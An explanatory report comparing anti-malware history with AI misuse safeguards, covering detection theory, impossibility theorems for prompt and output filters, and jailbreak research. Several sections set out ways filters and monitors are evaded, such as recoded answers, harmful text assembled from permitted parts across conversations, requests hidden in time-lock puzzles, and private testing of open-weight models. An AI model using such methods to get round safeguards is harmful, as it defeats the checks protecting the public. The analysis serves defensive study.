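# Why anti-malware defences fell short, and what that predicts for controls on AI misuse

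## Malware defences, AI misuse controls and how to compare them

Malware is software written to act against the interests of the person whose device runs it. It includes viruses, which copy themselves into other programs; ransomware, which locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays; and infostealers, which send copies of passwords and login tokens to a criminal. Malware persists even though companies have sold products to detect and remove it since the late 1980s and operating system makers later added their own controls.

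Some people want to use artificial intelligence (AI) models for serious harm, such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Developers try to stop them with misuse controls, several of which resemble antivirus tools. Some researchers use the history of computer security to predict how these controls will fare. How reliable their predictions are depends on what failed in malware defence and how similar the circumstances are.

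### From the first viruses to ransomware

The first known virus, Creeper, appeared in 1971 on Digital Equipment Corporation mainframes. Ten years later, Elk Cloner became the first to spread among ordinary users, on the Apple II. The computer scientist Fred Cohen coined the term "computer virus" in 1983, and in 1986 Brain became the first virus to circulate on IBM-compatible PCs. Most viruses of this period did nothing except reproduce. They spread slowly, on floppy disks, so the antivirus products that several firms launched in 1987 could go a long time between updates. That same year, Cohen argued that no algorithm can detect every possible virus.

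Later viruses altered or destroyed data, and the internet let them spread faster. Their authors hid malicious code in word-processor documents and then in emails, some of which infected a computer even if the user only previewed the message. One testing institute's archive held 28,613 distinct samples in 1994 and 333,425 in 2005. In 2007 alone, it counted almost 5.5 million new ones.

Much of today's malware serves a criminal business. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, lists 3,611 ransomware complaints and 63 newly identified ransomware variants for 2025. SC Media's *Cyber-enabled fraud, ransomware losses spike, FBI reports* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 3,156 complaints. Credential theft happens on a far larger scale. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 1.7 billion credentials stolen from 7.4 million infected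 devices in the first half of 2026, though this is the security company's own count, based on its monitoring of criminal markets. Thieves often put the data stolen from an infected device on sale within hours, for $10 to $50, as Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes, and some buyers use the logins to enter a company's network and plant ransomware.

### Four defences and their AI counterparts

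Signature scanning, the oldest of the main defences, searches files for signatures, which are byte patterns or file fingerprints that analysts have taken from known malware. Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does over time, so a program that suddenly starts encrypting thousands of documents sets off an alarm whatever its code looks like. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature that ties software to a named publisher, and devices can then warn about or block unsigned programs. In app-store review, the store's operator examines each program before customers can install it.

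The AI control most like a malware scanner is the filter, a classifier that reads prompts, answers or both and blocks those it judges harmful. Unlike a signature scanner, which only has to match bytes, a filter has to judge meaning. Behaviour monitoring works almost the same way in both fields, except that the AI developer monitors a user's account instead of a program. The developer looks at what the account does across many conversations and can warn its holder, restrict the account or close it. Access controls most resemble code signing and store review, because they too depend on who is asking. Their strictest form is verified access, in which a developer gives stronger or less restricted capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

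For what developers now deploy, a recent survey is GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which the research organisation published in August 2026. It deals with misuse by non-state actors, above all cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it sorts current practice into five kinds of measure at three levels:

| Level | Measure | What the developer does |
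|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-training data filtering | Removes dangerous material from the data before the model learns from it |
| Model | Post-training techniques | Trains the model further, for example to refuse harmful requests |
| Deployment | Monitoring | Watches how people use the model |
| Deployment | Access control | Decides who may use which capabilities |
| Governance | Pre-deployment evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities, to inform the terms of release and the design of safeguards |

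The "filtering" in the first row applies to training data, not to prompts and answers. The two model-level measures have no close parallel in antivirus. A general-purpose computer runs whatever program it receives, and nobody has found a way to build one that runs only benign software. An AI developer can at least try to build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge or declines to share it.

Developers combine these measures, a strategy known as defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next may cover. A second layer helps only to the extent that it stops attacks the first one misses. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same attacks.

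The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, covers controls that member companies use or are researching. It calls the field "nascent" and documents known limitations. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers, rates none of the available methods as wholly reliable. Outsiders can seldom check how well the controls work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

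### Measuring a detector

Scanners, filters and monitors are all detectors, and two numbers describe how well each performs. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Suppose a scanner examines 1,010 files, of which 10 are malicious. It flags 9 of the 10, a detection rate of 90 per cent, and 20 of the 1,000 harmless files, a false positive rate of 2 per cent. Of the 29 alarms, 20 are false because the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is only about 1 per cent.

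A designer can usually raise the detection rate by lowering the detector's threshold for flagging an item, but this also raises the false alarm rate. Both rates depend on the items used in the test. An adaptive attacker, one who studies a defence and changes method until the defence fails, will send items unlike those in the test, so a detection rate of 90 per cent against last year's malware does not guarantee the same rate against next year's.

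### What it means to fall short

The complaint that anti-malware defences fell short can mean either that malware still exists or that the defences prevented less harm than they could have. The first does not prove the second, although people often cite it as proof.

If defences stop 990,000 of a million attempted infections in a year, the remaining 10,000 victims still look like a large and persistent problem. Ten thousand attempts with no defences at all could produce the same number of victims, so that count alone cannot show how well defences work. Counts of malicious files are an even less direct measure of harm. The antivirus company Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 a day in 2025, 7 per cent more than the year before, according to *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*, a press release in The Daily Star. *Malware*, a statistics page from the German testing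 institute AV-TEST, gives a similar daily figure for new malicious and unwanted programs, but notes that many samples are active only briefly and few pose a permanent threat.

Prevalence and harm can even move in opposite directions. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, ransomware figured in 48 per cent of them, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. Yet 69 per cent of the ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Ransoms are only part of the damage. The FBI recorded a little over $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, about $9,000 per complaint, but warns that the total is artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and because some victims do not report any loss. Nobody has a good measure of what ransomware costs, so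 it is hard to say confidently whether the harm is rising or falling.

The claim that defences prevented less harm than they could have needs a different kind of evidence. It requires examples of better defences that were available and practical at the time but that people did not use. These could include a fix that existed for months before users installed it, or a precaution that a software maker skipped because its customers would suffer the loss instead. If malware persists only because perfect detection is impossible, AI developers should expect some misuse to get through and plan for it, but if much of the harm was avoidable, they can try to avoid repeating the mistakes.

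Security engineers tend to judge a defence by how much effort an attacker needs to get past it. In *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, published in Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Mrinank Sharma says that no system is perfect, but if getting through takes enough work, "that deters a lot of people". By that standard, a defence with known holes may still be effective.

### Who has drawn the comparison

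*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) directly compares AI protection with malware protection. Because no known method stops novel attacks on language models, the paper puts AI protection systems in a similar category to antivirus, as tools that reduce risk through layered defence, close observation and quick response but don't guarantee immunity. It deals with the safety of AI applications under attack, which overlaps with the misuse of models by their own users but is a separate problem.

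In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) draw a gloomier lesson from computer security as a whole. They examine safety fine-tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and jailbreaks, the prompts that get it to answer anyway. They begin with memory corruption attacks, in which an intruder gets a machine to treat data as instructions. Decades of defensive research on C and C++ did not end these attacks, and errors of this type still account for about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities. The effective remedies are to write the software in a language that rules the error out, such as Rust, or to prove the code correct. They argue that language models have the same underlying weakness, because the developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model as a single string with no strict boundary between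 them.

Their other main argument is that a new jailbreak takes so little effort that bloggers keep collections of working ones, while a new defence takes substantial work and often fails against the next method. They cite a study of nine attack methods and four defences which found the defences "generally ineffective", and a single short phrase that could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. Developers also add safety training late, after a model has already learned from a vast body of text, and retrofitted security tends to leave gaps. Williams-King and colleagues therefore predict that attackers will keep winning until defenders adopt "more principled" defences, by which they mean systems designed for security from the start, ideally with mathematical guarantees.

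The argument about cost has held up reasonably well. Bengio and colleagues found that prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to get round safeguards, had been succeeding slightly less often, but that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. They also saw some evidence that circumvention is becoming cheaper relative to defence. But the prediction covers only the training of the model itself, not filters or account bans, which operate outside the model. The paper also hardly mentions antivirus products, and it uses malware mainly as an example of software that behaves well when it detects a test environment.

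The remedy is also expensive. Williams-King and colleagues report that NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines to get down to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or four bugs in total. An average professional program of that length would contain between 6,000 and 20,000. They acknowledge that AI adds another problem, because a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and human intentions are hard to state precisely. The remedy could therefore be a long way off.

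### Conditions for carrying the lesson over

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* starts from the pessimistic premise, that current models can be talked into almost anything, and asks how a company that serves AI to customers might manage catastrophic misuse all the same. The question shifts attention from the model to the conditions of its use. Four of these decide how much of the malware experience applies:

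1. whether attackers can test their methods in private;
2. who can update the defence;
3. how much a single success costs society;
4. whether the defender sees the user.

Private testing gave malware authors a large advantage. An author can install an antivirus product on a disconnected computer, run a new program against it, and alter the program until the product no longer detects it. The vendor learns nothing until the program is released. Someone attacking a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers, has to send every attempt to the developer. As a rough illustration, if an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, each try has about a 7 per cent chance. The chance of at least one success is then 97 per cent for an attacker who can make fifty tries, and 19 per cent for one who loses the account after three. Real attackers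 learn from their failures and open new accounts, so the true gap is probably smaller. An attacker using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, can test privately, as malware authors do.

Control over updates also differs sharply. An antivirus vendor must get each new signature onto millions of machines that other people own, while the developer of a hosted model can change a filter once, on its own servers, for every user. Defenders of open-weight models are worse off than antivirus vendors because, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out, there is no effective way to update the safeguards of a model that people have already downloaded. The paper also warns that hosted models can leak and that others can independently reproduce their capabilities.

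A single failure could do more harm with AI misuse controls than with malware defences. Most malware infections do limited damage, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid can do much more, and a defence that stops 95 per cent of them is worth having. If a control stopped 95 per cent of attempts to build a biological weapon with AI, the harm from the remaining 5 per cent could outweigh the benefit of stopping the rest. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create such a weapon. Far fewer people attempt this than attempt fraud, and someone with a model's answer would still have more to do to produce a working weapon. Both facts lower the risk, but the standard still has to be much higher than the one society has come to accept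 for malware.

An antivirus vendor can examine a file but knows almost nothing about the person who wrote it. The developer of a hosted model can see an account's history, and sometimes a payment method or verified identity, and can act against the account as well as the message. This gives the developer an advantage over the antivirus vendor, but it depends on the account belonging to the person using it. Flashpoint observes that criminals increasingly use stolen credentials to log in as legitimate employees instead of breaking in, and an AI developer that relies on verified accounts is exposed to the same tactic.

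## Mathematical limits on detecting malware and harmful text

Pessimists about misuse controls can cite mathematical proofs as well as the record of antivirus products. Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can recognise every virus, and since 2023 other researchers have proved related theorems about filters on AI models. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the detector, the attacker and the computer, and some of those assumptions fit real systems much better than others.

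### Cohen's contradiction

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, counted a program as a virus if it can infect others, which means inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, into their code. His proof that no perfect detector exists runs as follows:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes, and its output is "virus" if the program infects others and "harmless" if it does not.
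2. Write a new program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), that starts by running D on CV's own code.
3. If the output is "virus", CV does nothing more. If the output is "harmless", CV infects another program.
4. An output of "virus" is therefore wrong, because CV then infects nothing.
5. An output of "harmless" is also wrong, because CV then infects something.

Both possible outputs are wrong, so D cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

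In 1991, Franz Steinparz pointed out a small gap in the argument. CV runs D, so if D were a virus, D would be right to label CV a virus. Selçuk, Orhan and Batur recount in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that Cohen had by then published a more formal proof based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that this question is undecidable. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans shows the link simply by taking any program P, confining its file changes to a disposable copy of the file system so that it cannot infect anything, and adding an infection step at the end. The combined program infects something only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem.

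Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, extends this reasoning from infection to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Defining malware as software that spies or encrypts, instead of software that infects, therefore does not make perfect detection possible. The theorem covers only what a program does, and checking whether its file contains a particular string of bytes is still easy.

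Cohen argued that detecting viruses by their behaviour is also undecidable. A compiler, which turns source code into software, can compile a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by his definition, though a legitimate one. Whether it does so on a given run depends on its input, so a monitor would have to judge the input by its appearance, which he had already shown to be undecidable. Evans, however, sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that watches a program run could not be perfect, because it can block a forbidden action when the program attempts it, without having to predict anything. But it is hard to define the forbidden actions so that they include everything malicious and nothing useful, as Cohen's compiler illustrates.

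### A virus with no error-free detector

Cohen's proof constructs a different program to defeat each detector. It leaves open whether somebody could write a perfect detector for each individual virus, which Cohen believed was always possible. David Chess and Steve White disproved this in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) with the example of a polymorphic virus, one that changes its own code as it copies itself.

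The virus, W, contains a subroutine that it runs on its own code, and it spreads only if the result is "no". The subroutine can differ from one copy to the next, so for any detector C, even one written only for W, some possible copy of W has C as its subroutine. If C's result for that copy is "yes", the copy does not spread, so C has raised a false alarm. If the result is "no", the copy spreads and C has missed it. Having a sample of W and understanding it completely does not help. Selçuk and colleagues explain that it also does not help to loosen the standard so that C can give either answer for programs infected with some other virus.

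Chess and White themselves called the practical effect small. One reason is that a scanner could flag everything built like W, including the copies that never spread. Those alarms are false by the proof's definition, but hardly any user would want to keep a copy of a virus, even one that never spreads.

### Programs of limited size

Undecidability proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so anyone who simulates a program for long enough will see it either finish or return to an earlier state, after which it must loop forever. Detection is therefore possible in principle, but the simulation would take far too long. Evans gives the example of a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2^131,072 possible memory states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (his figure of 81 digits is a slip).

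The computer scientist Spinellis studied a problem closer to the daily work of an antivirus company, that of deciding whether a file is descended from a known virus of limited length that mutates. He proved that doing this reliably is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time method for one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in the class. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Nobody had published an answer by late November, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on rumours of unpublished breakthroughs.

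The proof uses satisfiability, a problem already known to be NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A formula with N variables has 2^N combinations, so 6 variables give 64 and 60 give more than a billion billion.

Spinellis designed a virus that carries a formula, a counter and a flag, which starts as false. Each generation tests the combination of true and false values that matches the counter, sets the flag to true if the formula holds, and adds one to the counter. The formula "(A or B) and not A" has four combinations, and only "A false, B true" satisfies it. After four generations, the virus has tested them all and the flag is true. Suppose a detector has to determine whether a file is a descendant of this virus, and in that file the counter has reached its limit and the flag is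 true. The file is a descendant only if some combination satisfies the formula. A detector that was always right and fast would therefore solve the satisfiability problem fast.

Spinellis pointed out that an ordinary scanner can avoid the problem by ignoring the flag and the counter and looking only for the code that tests the formula. Its running time would then grow only in proportion to the length of the file, though it would raise false alarms on some files that resemble descendants but that the virus could never produce. He worried more about viruses that mutate so heavily that only very short patterns stay the same. He noted that an 18-gigabyte disk full of compressed music is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern by chance. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns and 18 billion places on the disk where one could start, so each would appear about four times on average.

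### What a defender can still do

These theorems rule out a detector that is right about every program, but they don't limit how often a detector can be right about the programs people actually write. They also allow a detector to avoid one kind of error entirely. Evans observes that a detector that always outputs "virus" misses nothing, and one that always outputs "harmless" never raises a false alarm. Antivirus companies look for a tolerable balance between missed viruses and false alarms.

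Selçuk and colleagues describe several tools that do well on undecidable problems by accepting some errors or sometimes giving no answer. One compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour. It caught all 14 variants of the email worms Netsky and Bagle, but none of the 7 variants of another worm, Sober, because of a limitation in the prototype. It raised no false alarms on a set of harmless programs, though it could not analyse 2.22 per cent of them. Another tool, MineSweeper, looks for malicious behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger such as a date. It found the trigger in every sample its developers tried, in 2 to 28 minutes. These tests were small and used malware that was not written to defeat these tools, so they are weak evidence of how the tools would perform against an adaptive attacker.

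A defender who accepts false alarms can block all unknown malware by allowing only approved software to run, though this also blocks harmless programs that nobody has approved yet. Cohen's proof does not rule this out, because his contradictory program would not be on the approved list either. But Cohen warned that cautious rules tend to forbid more and more sharing until users are cut off from one another, and he considered isolation the only provably safe policy of his time.

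### Recoded and assembled answers

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of argument to AI models. It treats a filter as a rule that sorts all possible texts into permitted and forbidden ones and replaces the forbidden ones with something else, such as a refusal. The paper focuses mainly on filters that judge meaning rather than those that search for listed words.

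Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to program text. Models read and write code, and a developer may want to block code that would act as malware. Whether code would do so is a property of its behaviour, so by the theorem no filter can decide correctly for every program. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the practical problem is still hard. Like a malware scanner, a filter on code will make mistakes, but it can still be useful, and it can refuse doubtful cases. The theorem has less bearing on harmful text that is not a program, such as plain-English advice about handling a pathogen.

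A separate theorem applies even when texts have a maximum length. It makes two main assumptions:

- The model can follow a user's instructions to recode its answer by any reversible rule, meaning any rule that the recipient could undo to get the original text back.
- Recoding does not make a forbidden text acceptable, as long as the recipient knows how to undo it.

Suppose a filter sees only the model's answer, and permits some texts but not others. For any permitted text A and forbidden text B, there is a reversible rule that swaps the two and leaves every other text unchanged. When the model's answer is A, the filter cannot distinguish an ordinary A from a recoded B, so it has to forbid A as well if the user might know the rule. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a consistent filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

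The proof sets an extreme standard, under which the filter must forbid a weather forecast because some rule would turn it into a weapon design, however unlikely it is that anyone is using that rule. A real filter can take that likelihood into account. The assumption about the model's abilities was also doubtful in 2023, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged, because models often made arithmetic mistakes and would have needed tools such as code interpreters to follow any rule reliably. That objection has weakened as models have improved and gained such tools.

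The least realistic assumption is that the filter checks only the answer. A user normally has to explain the recoding rule to the model, and a filter that checks the prompt and answer together can use that explanation too. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing theorem does not cover such filters. They point out, however, that a prompt can state the rule as a program, and working out what a program does is undecidable in general. The developer can avoid that problem by blocking any answer the filter cannot read, although this will frustrate people who have innocent reasons for wanting encoded data. Glukhov and colleagues also describe the most cautious option, a model limited to pre-approved prompts and answers, which would amount to a large lookup table.

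Even a filter that judged each text correctly could be bypassed, because acceptable parts can combine into a harmful whole. A forbidden text w can equal S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each part e is permitted and S is the structure that joins them. If the user requests the parts in separate conversations, a filter that judges one conversation at a time does not receive S. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two answers still lets through one bit of information each time, and a user can build any text from enough bits.

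How much this helps attackers depends on what they already know. They need to know S, or learn it from the model, and work out which parts to request. Someone who asked for a text's individual letters would gain nothing, because arranging them requires already knowing the text. The useful parts are large enough to contain expertise and ordinary enough to pass the filter. Extracting a text one bit at a time would reveal something new, but a text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 requests, which a developer who monitors accounts could well notice. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring. They want developers to treat harmful output as a security problem to manage rather than a classification problem that a better filter will solve.

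### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a prompt filter can work when it has less computing power than the model it protects. This is usually the case. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that developers like filters because adding one is cheaper and easier than retraining the model, but that a filter has to be smaller and quicker than the model.

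The theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. The maker can produce such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to solve it, and cannot speed this up by using many computers at once. In the original version, the solver receives a number r and a number n, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times to reach the solution:

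r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring uses the result of the one before it. The maker, who knows p and q, can replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If n is 2,048 bits long, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications, even if t is a billion. Cryptographers assume, but have not proved, that people who do not know the primes have no comparable shortcut.

Ball and colleagues prove that if time-lock puzzles exist, some models have no effective prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself. In the proof, an attacker takes a prompt that looks ordinary and hides a harmful request in it behind a puzzle, which the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Without solving the puzzle, the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, so it cannot simply block prompts it can't read. The proof also assumes that innocent users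 send a wide variety of prompts, which is true in practice.

Other versions of the theorem change what the filter can see or what the attacker shares with the model:

| What the filter reads | What the attacker and model share | Cryptographic assumption | Which filters fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No key | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those that run much faster than the model |
| Prompts | A secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All that run in polynomial time |
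| Prompts | The model's public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts and answers | No key | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model, when harm is hard to recognise |

No one has proved any of these assumptions. If P equals NP, one-way functions cannot exist and the theorems would lose their basis, as would much of the cryptography that protects banks and governments. A large quantum computer would break the original time-lock puzzle, but researchers have since built others from a problem that may resist quantum attack.

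A bigger weakness is that the theorems concern models built to fail. Ball and colleagues call their main example's behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological", and the versions with keys need a model that cooperates with the attacker. Developers do not normally train models to search prompts for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues answer that an outsider who cannot inspect a model has to allow for every way it might work, so a single bad example rules out a guarantee. They also warn that artificial weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from smart contracts, programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, by using a type of flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

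The version with a filter that reads both prompts and answers covers the case that Glukhov and colleagues left out, but it fits common kinds of misuse poorly because it assumes that judging the harm in an answer takes far more computation than the filter has. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of hidden harm is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Instructions for a weapon, by contrast, have to make sense to the person who asked for them, and a filter can usually read what a person can read, unless the model has disguised the text.

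*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34 per cent and Google's ShieldGemma 79 per cent. After the team rewrote the prompts to require extra computation to read, Llama Guard let through 66 to 88 per cent, depending on the method, and ShieldGemma 78 to 92 per cent. This is consistent with the theory, although the filters may have failed because their training included little text in those forms. Many of the original prompts also got through, and a lack of computing power is only one possible reason for that.

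Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that filtering needs access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. The first claim goes further than the theorems, which show only that the filters in the table cannot guarantee safety for every possible model. Such a filter may still work well on a particular model. Matching the model's computing power is not always enough either, because three of the four results in the table also apply to filters with more computing power than the model. Neither team's theorems cover filters that use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The developer can use such filters, but an outside auditor who sees only prompts and answers cannot, which is why Ball and colleagues want government auditors to have access to models' weights.

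## Signature scanning and how malware authors adapted to it

The theorems leave room for a scanner that recognises most of the malware people actually write. Signature scanners attempt this by keeping a list of malware that has already turned up. Each new entry goes through the same cycle:

1. Someone catches a sample. A customer may send in a suspicious file, or a scanner may report one to its maker.
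2. An analyst, or an automated system, confirms that the file is malicious and extracts a signature from it.
3. The vendor checks that the signature does not match harmless software.
4. The vendor distributes the signature to its customers.
5. The scanner on each customer's computer compares files with the list and blocks any that match.

The analyst has to decide how specific the signature should be. A fingerprint of a whole file identifies only that file and fails if a single bit changes. A byte pattern still matches when other parts of the file change, but a short one also matches harmless files. The four-byte patterns that worried Spinellis turn up by chance on a large disk, while a random 16-byte pattern almost certainly would not. However, many programs contain the same standard routines, so even a long pattern can cause false alarms.

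The malware spreads freely during every step before the last. Suppose it infects 1,000 computers a day, a sample takes two days to reach the vendor, the analysis takes one day and the update takes another. About 4,000 computers are infected before the signature protects any. Distribution used to be especially slow. The scanner that Microsoft included with MS-DOS 6.0 in 1993 could not update itself, so users had to download new signatures from a dial-up bulletin board and install them by hand. Daily updates have since shortened that step, but they cannot protect the people whose infections provide the first samples.

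### How long scanners take to catch up

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected malware that every scanner missed at first. Over 64 weeks in 2023 and 2024, they recorded results for files newly submitted to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with about 70 security products, and compared them with results from at least 30 days later. They found 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but at least five unrelated products later flagged as malicious. They describe such complete misses as rare, but their data can't show how rare, because they capped the number of ordinary malicious files they kept each week. Most people rely on a single scanner, which will miss more malware than the 70 products do together.

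In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues tracked the verdicts of 65 scanners on VirusTotal. They chose 14,423 Windows files first submitted on 31 August 2018, about half of which were flagged by at least one scanner that day. VirusTotal then rescanned the files daily for 396 days. The scanners changed their verdicts 2.57 million times, and 67 per cent of the changes coincided with an update to the scanner. But much of this was noise, as about 68 per cent of the changes came from a scanner switching its verdict and switching back the next day.

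Of the files that every scanner called harmless on the first day, only 19 per cent were never flagged later. If brief fluctuations are ignored, the figure is about 73 per cent. The share of all files whose verdict changed was 3 per cent when two scanners were enough to count a file as malicious, and 30 per cent when 40 were required. This suggests that a few scanners usually recognise malware early while many others detect it later or change their verdicts, although Zhu and colleagues did not know which of these files were malicious.

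They also found groups of scanners whose verdicts were nearly identical. A company that buys two products from the same group gets little extra protection, because the second tends to miss the same files as the first.

### Polymorphic and packed code

A signature can catch a program's copies only if they have something recognisable in common. In 1990, Mark Washburn wrote 1260, the first known polymorphic virus, based on an older virus called Vienna. He encrypted the main part of the code so that it looked like meaningless data until the virus ran. The decryption routine had to remain readable, so scanners could still have searched for that. Washburn therefore made the routine vary from copy to copy as well. This was possible because there are many ways to write the same operation, just as 3 + 1 and 6 − 2 both give 4.

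Packing also changes how malware looks without changing what it does. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and attaches a small routine that restores the program in memory when someone runs the file. An author can repack the same malware with different settings to get a file with a new fingerprint and few familiar bytes, without rewriting the malware.

Scanners cannot block every packed or disguised file, because legitimate companies also pack and disguise their code to protect it from copying. Zhu and colleagues tested scanners on 80 new files made by disguising two harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting program. Some scanners, including several with good reputations, raised many false alarms on such files.

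Antivirus companies responded by running suspicious code briefly in a simulated computer. Once the code has decrypted itself, the scanner can search it for an ordinary signature. This works well against a polymorphic virus, whose decrypted code stays the same, but less well against metamorphic malware, which rewrites all of its code. The companies also added heuristics, rules that look for suspicious instructions instead of exact matches. New techniques could take years to reach ordinary users. Microsoft's MS-DOS scanner could not detect polymorphic viruses until its final update in June 1996, six years after the 1260 virus appeared.

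That scanner recognised 1,234 viruses in 1993 and 2,371 after the final update. Kaspersky counted an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, or 1,234 every three and a half minutes. The comparison exaggerates the growth in distinct malware because Microsoft was counting viruses and Kaspersky counts files, many of which are versions of the same program.

Counts of families, or groups of related malware, give a better idea of how much distinct malware exists. Joyce and colleagues assigned 1.36 million malicious files to 6,787 families, an average of about 200 files each, even after leaving out near-duplicates from the same week. ITWeb's *Kaspersky ICS CERT* (2026) reports that Kaspersky blocked malware from 10,052 families on industrial control systems in the first quarter of 2026. Analysts can study thousands of families, but cannot write a signature by hand for each of half a million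 files a day.

### An experiment with disguised worms

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tested how well disguising malware hides it from scanners in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007). They started with three email worms, two versions of MyDoom and one of Klez, which four commercial scanners all recognised. They then used their own tool, which did not need the source code, to rewrite the worms so that they behaved the same but were harder to analyse. After confirming that the worms still worked, they repeated the scans. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three worms, while McAfee and AntiVir each caught two.

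The team also tested a research detector that looked for behaviour instead of exact bytes. Without running a program, it searched the code for a sequence of steps that would copy the program's own file to another location. It detected all three original worms but none of the disguised ones, because the disguise hid which system functions the code would call. In one version of the disguise, recovering the hidden values exactly required solving instances of satisfiability, the NP-complete problem that Spinellis used in his proof.

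The disguise made programs larger and slower, but not by enough to deter attackers, since malware runs on someone else's computer. The code of ordinary Linux programs more than tripled in size on average, and programs that do heavy computation took about 50 per cent longer to run. The tool was also fairly reliable, as only 11 of the 774 Linux programs it rewrote crashed.

Three worms and four scanners are too few to estimate how often real attackers succeeded, and Moser and colleagues had not seen their technique used in real attacks. But the results show that a detector can fail even if it looks for something more meaningful than a byte pattern. Moser and colleagues concluded that defenders also need to observe programs as they run, when most disguises stop working.

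### Testing in private

McAfee's scanner still recognised two of the disguised worms. Moser and colleagues found that the scanner's signature came from the worms' stored data, which the disguise had left unchanged. After they overwrote the relevant bytes, the scanner recognised neither the disguised worms nor the originals. They needed only a copy of McAfee's product, and no confidential information from the company.

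Malware authors could also buy anti-malware products. Their decisive advantage was that they could test their malware against these products in private, as often as they liked and without penalty. Even an effective signature therefore only delayed an author who was willing to keep trying.

If a scanner catches 95 per cent of the versions that a packer produces, an author who releases one at random has a 5 per cent chance of getting past it. An author who tests first will need about 20 versions, on average, to find one that passes, and can then release only that one. The scanner then detects none of the released malware, although a laboratory that tested it on a random selection of versions would still measure a 95 per cent detection rate. Getting past two such scanners would take an average of 400 versions if their misses were independent, which is still easy for an automated tool.

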